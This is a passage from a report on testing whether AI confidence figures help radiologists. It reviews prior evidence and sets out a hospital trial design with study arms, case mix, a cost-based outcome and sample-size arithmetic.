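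Experiments in which participants saw the AI's confidence did not have significantly better results than experiments in which they didn't. This is weaker evidence than a trial that varies only whether participants see the confidence, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and probably the quality of the confidence figures.

There is much less evidence about professionals in their own workplaces. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on matching people's trust to a system's abilities. They covered 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts. Radiologists have information that the system lacks, which should make a confidence figure more useful to them, but they also have less time to think about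 the figure than paid volunteers do.

### Designing a trial

A hospital can run its own trial without putting patients at risk by using old scans with diagnoses that laboratory tests later confirmed.

| What doctors see | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The scan | How well they do without the system |
| The scan and the system's answer | Whether the answer helps |
| The scan, the answer and its confidence figure | Whether the figure adds anything |
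| The scan, the answer and figures shuffled between cases | Whether doctors use the information or just react to seeing a number |

If the hospital can run only one comparison, it should compare doctors who see the system's answer and its confidence figure with doctors who see the answer alone. Without recruiting anyone else, it can also calculate how accurate the system is by itself on the same scans and how well a fixed rule would do. The rule would accept every answer above 90% confidence and pass the rest to a doctor. For those remaining cases, the hospital can use the answers of doctors who saw only the scan. If the rule does as well as doctors who see the figure, the hospital could let software sort the cases.

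A test should show doctors the advice at the same point as they would see it in practice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people for their own answer first, so that they could count how often people switched. But this also made everyone think about the case before seeing the advice, which a busy doctor may not do.

**Cases.** Suppose each doctor reads 60 scans, 40 from the fixed scanner and 20 from the portable one. Portable scans are only a tenth of the hospital's work, but a random sample would include too few of them to reveal a problem. The screen should show the confidence figure the system would actually give, even if the portable scanner makes that figure wrong. The trial should include enough confident errors by the system to show whether doctors catch them. Each doctor's scans should be drawn at random from a larger pool, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, so that the result doesn't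 depend on 60 particular scans.

The hospital should report results for the two kinds of scan separately, then weight them by how common each kind is in practice. If the confidence figure improved accuracy by 4 points on fixed scans and reduced it by 6 on portable ones, the trial's raw average would be a gain of 0.7 points. In the hospital's real mix of scans the gain would be 3 points, but accuracy would still fall for the sickest patients.

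The hospital can use average cost per case as the main outcome, because accuracy alone favours doctors who check everything. As elsewhere in this report, a check costs 1 and accepting a wrong answer costs 10. Suppose doctors without the confidence figure check half the answers and accept errors in 4% of cases. Their average cost is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the figure lets them check only 30% of answers while still accepting errors in 4% of cases, the average cost falls to 0.7, although accuracy is the same.

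The trial should also record how often doctors follow the system's right answers, how often they follow its wrong ones, and how long they take to decide. Asking doctors how much they trust the system can help explain the results, but the trial shouldn't use their trust to measure whether the system improved decisions.

**Sample size.** For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions needed in each arm is about

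7.85 × (variance in one arm + variance in the other) / difference².

In this example the variances are 3.7 and 3.8, mostly because of the rare but serious errors. The means differ by 0.2, so each arm needs about 1,470 decisions. If every decision were independent, 25 doctors reading 60 scans each would be enough. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, which multiplies the number of decisions needed by 1 + (scans per doctor − 1) × correlation. Fregosi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.04 between a person's first answers and 0.01 between their final ones. At 0.04 the multiplier is 3.36, and each arm needs about 83 doctors.

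Few hospitals have that many doctors to spare. If every doctor instead reads 30 scans with the figure and 30 others without it, differences between doctors largely cancel out, and about 50 doctors are enough. Half of them should start with the figure and half without it, because what they learn in the first part can affect the second. Doctors should get no feedback between scans unless they get it in their normal work, since seeing a few confident errors could change how they treat all the later scans.

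With fifty doctors, the hospital would get a less precise answer about confident errors. If each doctor sees five confident errors with the figure and five without it, the hospital has 250 decisions of each kind. That is enough to detect a change of about 12 percentage points in how often doctors accept such errors, if they accept around half. To detect a smaller change, the hospital would have to include more confident errors or recruit doctors from other hospitals.

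Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down what result would lead it to adopt the figure, including how large an increase in accepted errors on portable scans it would tolerate. If the result meets those criteria, the hospital can introduce the figure ward by ward in random order. Wards still waiting then serve as a comparison under real time pressure, which old scans can't reproduce.
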